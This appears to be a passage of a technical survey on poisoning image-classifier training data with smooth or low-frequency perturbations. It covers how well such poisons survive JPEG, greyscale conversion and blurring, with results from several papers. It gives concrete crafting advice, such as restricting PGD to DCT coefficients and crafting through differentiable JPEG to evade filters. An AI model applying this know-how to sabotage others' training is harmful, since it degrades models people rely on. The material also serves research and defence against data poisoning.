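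Meerza and colleagues also tried deliberately visible edits. An extra term in the loss moves $z$ towards a chosen attribute, such as a smile or a different hairstyle. On a collection of celebrity portraits, giving people curly hair lowered the victim model's accuracy to 51.8%, and black hair lowered it to 52.1%, both close to chance for two classes. A stranger would take the result for an ordinary edited photograph, but the owner has to be willing to publish a portrait with altered hair.

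## Can a smooth, low-frequency pattern poison a network?

Smooth patterns can damage training. In a 2022 experiment, random smooth patterns cut a ResNet-18's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 29% and 49%, compared with about 8% for an adversarial poison. There appears to be no published adversarial poison restricted to smooth patterns, so the evidence comes from synthetic poisons and from attacks on models that were already trained.

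### Two opposite constraints with one name

Researchers use "low-frequency constraint" in two senses. It can mean that the perturbation varies only gradually across the image, like soft shading. It can also mean that the perturbation changes only fine detail and leaves the image's own gradual variation intact.

Let $M_{\text{low}}$ be a grid of ones and zeros that keeps the slowest $n \times n$ coefficients of the DCT, and let $M_{\text{high}} = 1 - M_{\text{low}}$ keep all the others. With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the two requirements are

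$$M_{\text{high}} \odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta) = 0 \quad\text{(smooth perturbation)},$$

$$M_{\text{low}} \odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta) = 0 \quad\text{(fine detail only)}.$$

Each requirement removes exactly the coefficients that the other one leaves free, so only an unaltered image satisfies both.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, required smooth perturbations when they attacked finished classifiers. They passed every perturbation through

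$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(M_{\text{low}} \odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\big),$$

where IDCT is the inverse transform.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, use the phrase "low-frequency constraint" for a penalty that pushes the change into fine detail:

$$\mathcal{D}(x,\tilde{x}) = \|\mathrm{low}(x)-\mathrm{low}(\tilde{x})\|_1, \qquad \mathrm{low}(x) = W^{\top}(W x W^{\top})W.$$

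$W$ is the low-pass half of a wavelet transform. With the Haar wavelet, which they chose, $\mathrm{low}(x)$ replaces each block of 2 × 2 pixels with its average. A checkerboard of +8 and −8 averages to zero in every block, so it incurs no penalty. A change of +8 across one half of the picture and −8 across the other is unchanged by the averaging and incurs the full penalty.

On ImageNet, the penalty reduced the low-frequency part of the change by 94%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 98.56% to 98.01%. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the network features of altered and original images and is lower when the two sets are closer, fell from 4.63 to 3.90. The Carlini-Wagner attack made a smaller total change but had a distance of 12.14, and Luo and colleagues note that it leaves easily visible traces on smooth backgrounds.

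The ordinary adversarial poison already consists largely of fine detail. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) plotted the spectra of several poisons and found high-frequency perturbations in the class-targeted adversarial one, while the error-minimizing one was smoother. They then designed a new poison to be high-frequency by alternating between the class-targeted attack and an attack on contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels by matching altered views of the same image. None of the training methods they tried on this poison exceeded 32.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A poisoner who wants a smooth pattern therefore has to suppress the fine detail that the standard attack tends to produce.

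### Random patterns from a few cosine waves

For their synthetic smooth poisons, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues drew an $n \times n$ block $Z_c$ of Gaussian random numbers for each class $c$ and each colour channel. They padded it with zeros to 32 × 32 and added its inverse DCT to every image in the class:

$$\delta_c = \mathrm{IDCT}\begin{pmatrix} Z_c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde{x}_i = x_i + \delta_{y_i}, \qquad \|\delta_c\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255}.$$

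A 4 × 4 block keeps 16 of the 1,024 coefficients in each channel, so 480 random numbers define the poison for all ten classes and 50,000 images. A 2 × 2 block can combine only a flat tint, a left-to-right fade, a top-to-bottom fade and the product of the two fades. Even in an 8 × 8 block, the shortest wave along either side is about nine pixels long.

The table shows the results of training a ResNet-18 on each poison for 100 epochs. The last three rows give other poisons from the same experiment for comparison.

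| Poison (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Coefficients kept per colour | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 block | 4 | 53.51% | 45.36% |
| 3 × 3 block | 9 | 43.36% | 42.71% |
| 4 × 4 block | 16 | 48.59% | 48.59% |
| 5 × 5 block | 25 | 47.16% | 29.12% |
| 6 × 6 block | 36 | 51.04% | 39.40% |
| 7 × 7 block | 49 | 53.72% | 32.74% |
| 8 × 8 block | 64 | 75.96% | 41.54% |
| Four colour patches, class-wise | – | 24.51% | 11.45% |
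| Random colour at every pixel, class-wise | – | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| Class-targeted adversarial, 250 steps | – | 57.30% | 8.15% |

The 3 × 3 pattern gives a peak accuracy about 14 points lower than the adversarial poison does, but a final accuracy more than 34 points higher. It therefore does more damage than the adversarial poison if the victim uses clean validation data to stop training early, but much less if the victim trains to the end. All the smooth patterns except the 8 × 8 one give a lower peak than the 250-step adversarial poison, though a 100-step adversarial poison comes within two points of the 3 × 3 pattern's peak.

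The effect of block size is unclear from these figures. Final accuracy drops by 19 points between the 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 blocks, then rises by 10 at the next size. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report one result per size, so much of this variation may come from the particular random numbers drawn. They observe that networks seem to learn the patterns more slowly as the block grows, which fits the jump in peak accuracy at 8 × 8.

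Besides being smoother than an adversarial poison, these patterns are random, so they contain no features of another class. All images of a class also share one pattern, which the victim can use as a label. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much damage an equally smooth adversarial poison would do.

### Flat patches of colour

The colour patches in the table do more damage than any of the cosine patterns, both at the peak and at the end of training. To make the patches, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues divided the image into regions and randomly chose one of two values for each colour channel in each region. In the four-region version, each region is a square of 16 × 16 pixels.

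| Regions (class-wise) | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.83% | 74.79% |
| 2 | 34.96% | 31.14% |
| 4 | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| 16 | 24.54% | 20.32% |
| 64 | 33.21% | 13.00% |

The single region has so little effect partly because it allows too few tints. Two possible values in each of three channels give eight tints for ten classes, so some classes must share a tint, and the victim network has to use the image content to tell them apart. Four regions allow 4,096 patterns.

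A pattern of four large squares is also mostly low-frequency. If each value is +8 or −8 at random, on average about 82% of the pattern's energy lies in the lowest-frequency 2 × 2 DCT coefficients. The rest forms the sharp borders between squares. Low frequency alone therefore can't explain why the cosine patterns are weak, since the squares have most of their energy in the same few waves and reduce final accuracy to 11.45%.

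The borders may account for the difference, because convolutional networks respond readily to local edges. The pattern's strength may matter too. If the patches use the two ends of the permitted range, they change every colour value by the full 8 steps. A single cosine wave that peaks at 8 has a typical change of 5.7, and the product of a horizontal and a vertical wave only 4. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues don't describe how they scaled their cosine patterns, but if each pattern only peaked at the limit, the patches had a considerable advantage at the same nominal budget.

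That advantage comes with greater visibility. A full-budget pattern has the lowest PSNR the budget allows, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe the patches as "slightly perceptible". They report that the cosine patterns do not achieve low test accuracy, so neither construction combines good concealment with heavy damage.

A coarse patch pattern can apparently vary within a class and still do damage, as long as the victim can predict the label from it. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) introduced LSP, a synthetic poison that gives every image its own patch pattern but keeps the patterns within a class similar. The patterns have a typical change of up to 6 steps. In a later test by Cai and colleagues, LSP reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.54%. This is relevant to adversarial poisons, which also differ from image to image.

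### How to restrict projected gradient descent

A poisoner could make a smooth adversarial poison by changing the variables of the attack. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, did this for attacks on finished models. Instead of the pixels, the attack adjusts a small block $v$ of DCT coefficients:

$$\delta = \mathrm{IDCT}\begin{pmatrix} v & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \Big[\mathrm{DCT}\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}\Big)\Big]_{1:n,\,1:n}.$$

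The formula on the right lets the poisoner do this with little computation. After the crafting model computes the usual gradient with respect to each pixel, the poisoner applies the DCT to that gradient, discards everything outside the $n \times n$ lowest-frequency coefficients, and takes a step using those that remain. On CIFAR-10 with an 8 × 8 block, the attack would control 192 numbers per image instead of 3,072.

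Two parts of ordinary PGD would undo the restriction. The sign function turns a smooth gradient into flat areas of plus and minus with sharp borders, much like the colour patches. The poisoner should therefore apply it to the coefficients, or use the gradient without it. Clipping cuts off the tops of the waves, which also adds fast frequencies. A safe replacement is to shrink the whole perturbation until its largest value fits:

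$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_\infty}\Big).$$

This keeps the pattern smooth, but a single high peak then shrinks the change to every other pixel, leaving part of the budget unused. Alternating between filtering and clipping until the perturbation satisfies both limits would waste less of it. The alternation converges because each limit defines a convex set, which an LPIPS limit does not.

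None of the studies that restrict an attack in this way trained a new network on the altered images. Among the nearest published results, *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) instead relates a poison's frequency to how long its crafting model was trained. Briefly trained crafting models produce low-frequency perturbations, while fully trained ones, including the one behind the class-targeted adversarial poison, produce high-frequency perturbations. The paper's pictures show the same pattern for losses that the poisoner maximizes. The paper attributes this to the frequency principle, the tendency of networks to learn slow variation before fine detail.

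A poisoner could therefore make a smoother adversarial poison without a DCT by stopping the crafting model's training early. But an early model has learned less about the classes, so the poison may contain coarse features of the target class and few of the detailed ones that appear to make adversarial poisons so damaging.

FUSE, the poison of Cai and colleagues, offers the best evidence that an optimized perturbation can work at low frequencies. At every training step, they remove a random band of frequencies from the poisoned images, so the generator can't depend on any one band. A ResNet-18 trained on poisoned images with the high frequencies filtered out reached only 10.13% accuracy, against 90.41% for filtered clean images. However, "low" has a looser meaning here, because the filter keeps waves that repeat every four pixels. Like the random patterns, FUSE only has to mark each class.

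### What smoothness costs an attack on a trained model

Attacks on trained classifiers give some idea of how much strength an adversarial perturbation loses when it has to be smooth. Guo and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a network, on 224×224-pixel ImageNet photographs. The typical change below is derived from the mean squared error they reported.

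| Waves kept in each direction | Numbers the attack controls | Success rate | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 steps |
| Slowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 steps |
| Slowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 steps |
| Slowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 steps |

With one sixty-fourth of the coefficients, the attack still fooled the network every time. The squared error was 2.5 times as large, so the typical change was about 1.6 times as large, which is well below 8 steps. Large photographs evidently have many smooth adversarial perturbations, and the attack begins to fail only when the pattern becomes very coarse.

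Smoothness can also help an attacker who has no access to the network's gradients and has to guess. Guo and colleagues cut the median number of queries in one such attack from 4,020 to 1,128 by guessing only smooth changes. In *Guessing Smart* (2018), Brunner, Diehl and colleagues drew their guesses from Perlin noise, a soft random texture from computer graphics, and their success rate within 15,000 queries rose from 33% to 57%. A poisoner gains little from this because the crafting model already supplies exact gradients.

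When the attacker has gradients, the benefit of using low frequencies depends on the model under attack. Sharma and colleagues attacked ImageNet models using only the lowest-frequency 128 × 128 of 299 × 299 coefficients, about 18%. These smooth perturbations worked much better than unrestricted ones against leading defences of the time, which combined an adversarially trained network with an image-cleaning step. They worked less well against a normally trained network. Masks that kept middle, high or random frequencies did worse than the low-frequency mask, so the gain against the defences didn't come just from having fewer numbers to adjust.

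The CIFAR-10 results are less favourable to smooth attacks. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network at 8/255 with ten steps, using the network's own gradients.

| DCT block kept (CIFAR-10) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (no restriction) | 54.6% |
| 24 × 24 | 48.1% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5% |

The network misclassified 12.9% of the test images even without an attack, so the 4 × 4 attack may have added little. Sharma and colleagues attribute the loss to the small images, which offer few frequencies to choose from. A 4 × 4 block keeps the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, as the successful ImageNet attack did, but on CIFAR-10 this leaves only 48 numbers to adjust. Almost all the poisoning experiments with smooth patterns use CIFAR-10, so they probably understate what a smooth poison could do with large photographs.

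At the same budget, smooth perturbations are no harder to see than unrestricted ones, and may be easier to see. At 16/255, Sharma and colleagues judged smooth perturbations perceptible and unrestricted ones imperceptible, which fits the eye's greater sensitivity to coarser patterns. Guo and colleagues call all their smooth perturbations imperceptible, but the typical change was only 2 or 3 steps. Both judgements rest on sample pictures. They are compatible if a smooth pattern is hard to see when faint but becomes visible at a lower budget than grain does. A poisoner who switches to smooth shading may then have to reduce the budget too, and both changes would reduce the damage.

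### Why training may respond differently

An attack that fools trained models can still make a weak poison, as with recolouring and warping. A smooth perturbation is somewhat like recolouring, because an attack limited to low frequencies will probably push a cat towards "frog" by tinting the picture or shading parts of it. Real photographs vary in lighting and background by far more than 8 steps, so clean photographs would often contain the same tints, and the victim model might learn to ignore them. Fine detail that points to another class competes with less natural variation.

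The order in which networks learn, however, suggests that a smooth pattern could work. If networks learn slow variation first, a smooth adversarial poison could mislead the victim from the earliest epochs. This would reduce the high peak accuracy that is the adversarial poison's main weakness against early stopping. As expected, peak accuracy is lower with the 3 × 3 random pattern than with the 250-step adversarial poison, but it is much higher with the 8 × 8 pattern.

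If the attacker can adjust very few coefficients, the perturbations for all cats might also look alike. The poison would then resemble a class-wise pattern that happens to point towards frogs. It could be stronger than random shading, because the victim network would learn a wrong association as well as a shortcut, but it could also be easier to expose by averaging the images of a class. To separate these effects, researchers would have to craft the class-targeted poison at several block sizes, keeping the typical change the same, and train new networks on each version.

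Adversarial training easily undoes the standard adversarial poison, but it may work less well against a smooth one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may leave networks weak against smooth perturbations because it rarely generates any. A victim's adversarial training might therefore fail to find the smooth change that would cancel a smooth poison, even if that change lies within the defence radius.

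## Does the poison survive compression, blurring and low-pass filtering?

The standard adversarial poison does not survive strong JPEG compression. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with class-targeted poisons reached 8.17% accuracy, and one trained on the same images after compression reached 83.87%. Greyscale conversion and very light blurring left the poison almost intact.

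A victim can apply a filter like this without suspecting poisoning or intending a defence, since many websites recompress photographs when users upload them. Hiding the perturbation from viewers doesn't prevent this, and compression erases fainter changes more easily.

### What each operation removes

JPEG separates an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and applies the DCT to every block. It then rounds each coefficient $c$ to a multiple of a step $q$:

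$$c' = q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/q).$$

The steps are generally larger for fast waves, and all of them grow as the quality setting falls. With the usual tables, the step for the fastest brightness wave is 50 at quality 75 and 255 at quality 10. Grey grain that alternates between +8 and −8 adds about 53 to that wave's coefficient. On a plain surface, where the coefficient starts near zero, quality 75 rounds 53 to 50 and keeps most of the grain, while quality 10 rounds it to zero.

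A uniform brightening of 8 grey levels survives compression better. It adds 64 to the coefficient for the block's average, which JPEG at quality 10 rounds to the nearest multiple of 80. About four blocks in five therefore become 10 grey levels brighter, and the rest stay the same.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) point out in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* that it is hard to say which frequencies JPEG removes from an image as a whole. JPEG compresses each block separately, so it also changes some of the slow variation across the image.

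Greyscale conversion keeps only a pixel's brightness, to which green contributes most, so a tint that adds 8 steps to red and subtracts 8 from blue changes brightness by only 1.5 steps. Grain that changes all three colours by the same amount is unaffected.

A Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, and its standard deviation σ controls how much weight the neighbours get. With a filter three pixels wide and σ = 1, stripes that alternate between +8 and −8 from pixel to pixel shrink to less than ±1, but with σ = 0.1 they hardly change.

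Cai and colleagues build their low-pass filter with a Fourier transform of the whole image and usually set the cut-off at half the highest frequency. This keeps about a fifth of the coefficients.

Blurring and Fourier filtering weaken the photograph and the perturbation by the same factor at any given frequency. JPEG's rounding also depends on the size of each coefficient, so it keeps a strong edge but removes faint grain at the same frequency. JPEG is therefore probably better suited to removing a poison.

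### Compression against twelve poisons

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* tested greyscale conversion, JPEG at quality 10, and a reduction to 2 bits per colour channel, which leaves four possible values in each. The researchers applied each operation to the training images only, trained a ResNet-18 for 60 epochs, and tested it on clean images. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for six of the twelve poisons. SEP is an adversarial poison crafted against several checkpoints of a model instead of one. HYPO lowers the training loss like an ordinary error-minimizing poison, but it is crafted with a model already fully trained on clean data.

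| Poison | Kind | No filter | 2 bits per colour | Greyscale | JPEG, quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.68% | 88.65% | 92.41% | 85.38% |
| Class-targeted | adversarial | 8.17% | 45.99% | 9.11% | 83.87% |
| SEP | adversarial | 3.85% | 47.43% | 3.57% | 84.37% |
| HYPO | error-minimizing | 71.54% | 83.50% | 61.86% | 85.45% |
| EM | error-minimizing | 21.05% | 36.46% | 93.01% | 81.50% |
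| REM | error-minimizing | 25.44% | 40.77% | 92.84% | 82.28% |
| LSP | synthetic | 19.07% | 66.19% | 82.47% | 83.01% |

After JPEG compression, both adversarial poisons lower the victim's accuracy by less than two points compared with clean images compressed the same way. The compression itself lowers clean accuracy by about nine points. Adversarial training gave similar accuracy in this study (83.31% on the class-targeted poison) but took about seven times as long.

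The error-minimizing poisons EM and REM lose almost all their effect under greyscale conversion, while the adversarial ones lose almost none. The paper again attributes the difference to the crafting model's stage of training. The early-stage models used to craft EM and REM produce perturbations that are smooth and differ strongly between the colour channels.

HYPO helps distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that which filter works depends on whether the poison raises or lowers the loss. HYPO lowers the loss, like EM, but uses a fully trained crafting model, like the adversarial poisons. JPEG worked against it and greyscale conversion did not, as the crafting-model explanation predicts. However, HYPO did little damage even without a filter, so there was little to undo.

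The quality setting makes a large difference:

| JPEG quality | Clean | Class-targeted adversarial | SEP, adversarial | EM, error-minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 93.06% | 11.97% | 8.06% | 21.98% |
| 70 | 91.85% | 57.45% | 59.09% | 42.23% |
| 50 | 90.80% | 77.98% | 82.25% | 54.22% |
| 30 | 89.49% | 84.82% | 87.57% | 70.48% |
| 10 | 85.38% | 83.87% | 84.37% | 81.50% |

If a website compressed an owner's photographs at quality 90, they would keep nearly all their protection, but at quality 70 they would lose most of it. Between 70 and 30, the adversarial poisons are more fragile than EM, which is consistent with their finer grain. A victim who expects an adversarial poison would do better to compress at quality 30 than at quality 10.

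Doubling the budget to 16/255 did not help the class-targeted poison survive compression at quality 10, and the victim still reached 84.19% accuracy. Grain of ±16 adds only about 105 to the coefficient of the highest-frequency wave. Compression at this quality rounds that coefficient to the nearest multiple of 255, so an addition of less than half that step is rounded away.

To check that compression removes what the victim has learned, the researchers took a network trained on the class-targeted poison and tested it on poisoned images. It classified all of them correctly, but accuracy fell to 11.33% when they put the images through their filter first.

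Compression also works when the owner has poisoned only one class. When every automobile image was poisoned by the class-targeted method, a victim recognized none of the clean automobiles, but with JPEG it recognized 93.9% of them. Recovery was less complete on the 100-class ImageNet subset, where JPEG raised accuracy from 24.64% to 44.74%, while a network trained on compressed clean images reached 58.20%. For CIFAR-100, the paper lists 83.77% after compression of the class-targeted poison, which must be an error because clean data gave only 77.44%. The 58.18% listed for SEP is plausible and matches the accuracy from compressed clean data.

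### Why Gaussian smoothing failed in 2021

Fowl and colleagues tried smoothing against the class-targeted poison, but it raised accuracy only to 11.94%, from 7.25% without a defence. They concluded that previously proposed defences other than adversarial training were ineffective. Two years later, however, simple compression restored accuracy to more than 80%.

The difference lies mainly in the operation. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* also tested a Gaussian blur, and accuracy on the class-targeted poison was only 9.26%. That filter was 3 pixels wide with σ = 0.1, so a directly adjacent pixel got a weight of $e^{-50}$ relative to the centre, which left the images effectively unchanged. Fowl and colleagues don't report how strong their blur was, but their result is what one would expect from a weak one.

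Colour can't account for the gap, since greyscale conversion alone left accuracy at 9.11%. Stronger smoothing weakens the poison. Replacing each pixel with the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood gave 21.82%, and taking the median gave 32.75%. These figures are low partly because the filters also harm training on clean data. A network trained on mean-filtered clean images reached just 45.32%, perhaps because it was trained only on blurred images and tested on sharp ones. Median filtering allowed 85.94% on clean data, so much of the poison evidently survives it.

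A mismatch between filtered training images and unfiltered test images matters much less for JPEG compression. Compressing the test images as well lowered accuracy on the class-targeted poison from 83.87% to 78.65%.

Other kinds of preprocessing restored little accuracy in the 2021 tests. Adding random noise as large as the poison left accuracy at 6.55%, presumably because the network could still learn the fixed poison when the noise around it varied. Accuracy was 15.86% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and 24.61% with differentially private training, which clips the training gradients and adds noise to them.

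### Crafting with the filter in mind

A poisoner who expects compression can include it in the crafting process. For an adversarial poison, the objective would become

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\sum_i L\big(F(J(x_i+\delta_i);\theta^{*}),\,y_i\big),$$

where $J$ is JPEG compression. The obstacle is the rounding. A small change to an input usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A differentiable version of JPEG replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation, such as $\mathrm{round}(c)+(c-\mathrm{round}(c))^3$, whose slope is not zero except at whole numbers.

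*Image Shortcut Squeezing* tried this with EM, which is not an adversarial poison, by adding a differentiable greyscale step, a differentiable JPEG step, or both to the crafting process.

| EM crafted to resist | Budget | No filter | Greyscale | JPEG | Greyscale and JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8/255 | 21.05% | 93.01% | 81.50% | 83.06% |
| Greyscale | 8/255 | 17.81% | 16.60% | 76.71% | 74.16% |
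| JPEG | 8/255 | 17.11% | 89.18% | 83.11% | 82.85% |
| Both | 8/255 | 48.93% | 46.29% | 69.48% | 66.26% |
| Nothing | 16/255 | 19.32% | 80.60% | 84.32% | 82.12% |
| Greyscale | 16/255 | 10.01% | 12.14% | 50.14% | 52.07% |
| JPEG | 16/255 | 21.63% | 64.83% | 68.21% | 81.22% |
| Both | 16/255 | 19.71% | 22.68% | 28.94% | 30.51% |

Greyscale conversion was easy to resist, since the poisoner only has to put the change into brightness, but JPEG compression was harder to resist at 8/255. The researchers also tried using real compression in the forward pass and an approximate gradient in the backward pass, and the victim still reached 83.70% accuracy.

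They write that the results at 16/255 follow the same pattern, but the last row of the table doesn't. With twice the budget, a poison crafted against both operations held accuracy to about 30% even when the victim used both. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper gives two figures for ordinary EM under JPEG at this budget, 84.32% and 63.44%. Either way, the poison needed twice the permitted change to survive. A perturbation that uses all of that budget has a PSNR of 24 dB, well below the usual 30 dB threshold.

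Wang, Tian and colleagues, in *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, had more success against milder compression. They judged perturbations of 8/255 visible in their sample pictures and worked at 4/255. The table shows how JPEG compression at quality 75 affected several poisons on CIFAR-10, averaged over five victim architectures.

| Poison (4/255) | ResNet-18, uncompressed | ResNet-18, JPEG 75 | Average, uncompressed | Average, JPEG 75 |
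|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.49% | 92.14% | 90.29% | 88.34% |
| Error-maximizing, untargeted | 9.20% | 46.35% | 17.62% | 52.91% |
| Class-targeted | 11.70% | 63.12% | 25.92% | 67.87% |
| Error-minimizing | 16.51% | 56.62% | 17.82% | 49.34% |
| Their poison | 10.26% | 69.24% | 11.45% | 63.53% |
| Their poison, crafted through JPEG | 10.05% | 35.25% | 11.80% | 39.12% |

Even compression at quality 75 undid much of the damage from the adversarial poisons. It changed clean images by about 6 steps per pixel on average, more than the poison's maximum of 4. These poisons are apparently class-wise, because the paper lists the usual sample-wise version separately. They may behave differently from that version.

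The poison that Wang, Tian and colleagues crafted through JPEG is not adversarial. It lowers the entropy of the crafting model's prediction, which makes the model confident without steering it towards a wrong class:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p=F(J(x+\delta)).$$

They then average the perturbations within each class and alternate between updating the crafting model and the poison. Including compression in the crafting process lowered average accuracy after compression by 24 points. The improvement persisted at quality 85, where accuracy averaged 41.51%, even though the poison was crafted for quality 75.

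This is encouraging for a poisoner whose images will pass through an ordinary website, but the victim can choose a lower JPEG quality. At quality 10, the rounding steps are up to ten times as large as at quality 75, and the JPEG-aware version of EM failed at 8/255.

### Spreading the perturbation across frequencies

FUSE takes a broader approach and prepares for the loss of any frequency band. Its generator computes a perturbation δ from each image. During training, Cai and colleagues remove the random band with the Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ and a mask $M$ of zeros and ones:

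$$T(x+\delta)=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M\odot\mathcal{F}(x+\delta)\big).$$

The generator has to keep the loss $L(F(T(x+\delta)),y)$ low whichever band is missing. A second term rewards it for spreading its energy. Let $e_k$ be the perturbation's energy in wave $k$, and $p_k$ that wave's share of the total:

$$p_k=\frac{e_k}{\sum_j e_j},\qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

The entropy $H$ is zero if a single wave has all the energy and highest if every wave has an equal share, so the generator minimizes $-H$ to spread the energy evenly. The third part, cross-band guidance, splits the poisoned image into slow and fast halves. It uses the crafting model's prediction for the fast half as the target for the slow half, because Cai and colleagues expect fast perturbations to mislead a classifier more strongly. This part also includes the similarity term that preserves the image's appearance.

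The table shows ResNet-18 accuracy with and without a low-pass filter at half the highest frequency.

| Poison | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-100, no filter | CIFAR-100, low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66% | 90.41% | 76.27% | 63.20% |
| EMN | 16.42% | 23.56% | 3.95% | 28.64% |
| LSP | 13.54% | 54.16% | 9.00% | 28.25% |
| TUE | 10.03% | 52.16% | 1.21% | 58.64% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 41.97% | 8.35% | 37.54% |
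| PUE | 10.62% | 23.60% | 2.62% | 56.23% |
| FUSE | 9.41% | 10.13% | 1.10% | 4.45% |

Of the method's three parts, random masking contributes most to the poison's survival under filtering. Without it, accuracy on filtered CIFAR-10 rose to 57.35%, compared with 15.13% without the entropy term and 17.00% without cross-band guidance. With all three parts, even a budget of 2/255 kept accuracy under the filter down to 15.53%.

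Cai and colleagues conclude that existing unlearnable examples depend mainly on high frequencies. That is too general for CIFAR-10, where this filter weakened EMN (the same error-minimizing poison as EM) and PUE only slightly. The conclusion also conflicts with *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, which describes EM and LSP as low-frequency poisons. The LSP results may help to reconcile the two papers. LSP's flat patches should mostly survive the filter, but their sharp borders do not, and accuracy rose by 40 points, so the borders may have caused much of the damage.

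None of the poisons that Cai and colleagues compare with FUSE is adversarial, so the table doesn't show how this filter affects adversarial poisons. The JPEG results suggest that an adversarial poison would lose much of its effect. It would be simple to test this directly, and also to train an adversarial attack with the same random masks.

Strong compression weakens FUSE too. When Cai and colleagues combined JPEG with their low-pass filter on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 10.98% at quality 90, 25.41% at quality 50 and 54.56% at quality 10. Only the results at the highest qualities fit their description of near random guessing across a wide range. The description fits the ImageNet subset better, where accuracy was 5.70% at quality 10, compared with 54.60% for clean data. FUSE also withstood D-VAE, a defence that rebuilds each image with a neural network. Accuracy after D-VAE was only 12.23% for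 FUSE, compared with 91.42% for EMN.

### Adding a colour shift to an adversarial poison

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on adversarial poisons and low frequencies. Its method, DUNE, adds two perturbations to each image. The first is an ordinary class-targeted perturbation at 8/255, computed with 30 steps of PGD. The second adds one constant to each of the red, green and blue channels, with the same three constants for every image in a class. This produces a flat tint, which has a spatial frequency of zero.

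Both parts push an image towards the same wrong class without changing its label. The researchers find the tint with particle swarm optimization, which moves a set of candidate shifts through the space of colours and needs no gradients. They add a penalty when PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS passes a chosen threshold. They can also replace the single crafting model with an ensemble of five checkpoints.

Their ablation tests each part separately. These are the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10:

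| Perturbation | No filter | Greyscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel part | 28.59% | 18.68% | 80.66% |
| Pixel part, ensemble | 12.77% | 9.82% | 80.65% |
| Tint | 32.41% | 70.93% | 47.25% |
| Tint, ensemble | 20.70% | 64.44% | 31.93% |
| Both parts | 26.28% | 17.99% | 42.54% |
| Both parts, ensemble | 12.54% | 11.85% | 31.18% |

The tint alone is a rare example of a smooth adversarial poison, although it is class-wise and not bound by the usual norm budget. It does considerable damage and keeps much of its effect under JPEG, but loses most of it under greyscale conversion. The pixel part is more vulnerable to JPEG than to greyscale conversion. Combined, the two withstand each operation better than the part more vulnerable to it does alone. On 100 ImageNet classes, the full method held accuracy to 7.93% after JPEG, slightly above the 6.78% without a filter.

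A victim who knows about the tint can remove it. Subtracting each image's average red, green and blue would cancel a constant shift exactly, except where colours had reached 0 or 255. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues combined per-image colour normalization with JPEG, accuracy on their poison, DUNE, rose to 67.97%. The same combination gave 81.28% on the ordinary class-targeted poison, so DUNE kept some advantage. ECLIPSE, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, raised accuracy on DUNE to 57.49% and on the class-targeted poison to 86.33%.

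### The visual cost of surviving a filter

Moving energy to low frequencies helps a poison survive JPEG, but so far the smooth part has usually depended on colour, which a victim can remove while losing about two points of clean accuracy. A smooth pattern in brightness alone should survive both JPEG and colour removal. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* tested something close to this by giving LSP larger patches of 16 × 16 pixels with the same value in all three channels. The victim reached 93.01% accuracy without any filter, so the pattern was nearly harmless. Photographs already vary a lot in brightness, so a faint grey patch may be a poor clue to the class.

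A poisoner therefore needs perturbations that work in several bands, and has to share a limited budget among them. Simply averaging the EM and class-targeted perturbations was not enough, since the victim still reached 36.07% accuracy without a filter and 84.62% after JPEG. Greyscale conversion lowered accuracy to 18.93%, apparently because it removed the EM perturbation and left the class-targeted adversarial one in place.

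FUSE avoids much of this trade-off, with PSNR and LPIPS as good as its competitors', but it only has to mark each class. DUNE changes the image more because it adds the tint to an 8/255 perturbation. SSIM does little to limit the tint, because a uniform shift barely affects the score. Adversarial training on the tint alone reached only 42.47%, which suggests that the shift exceeded the defence radius. Someone without the original might mistake the tint for a different camera setting, but the two versions would probably look different side by side.

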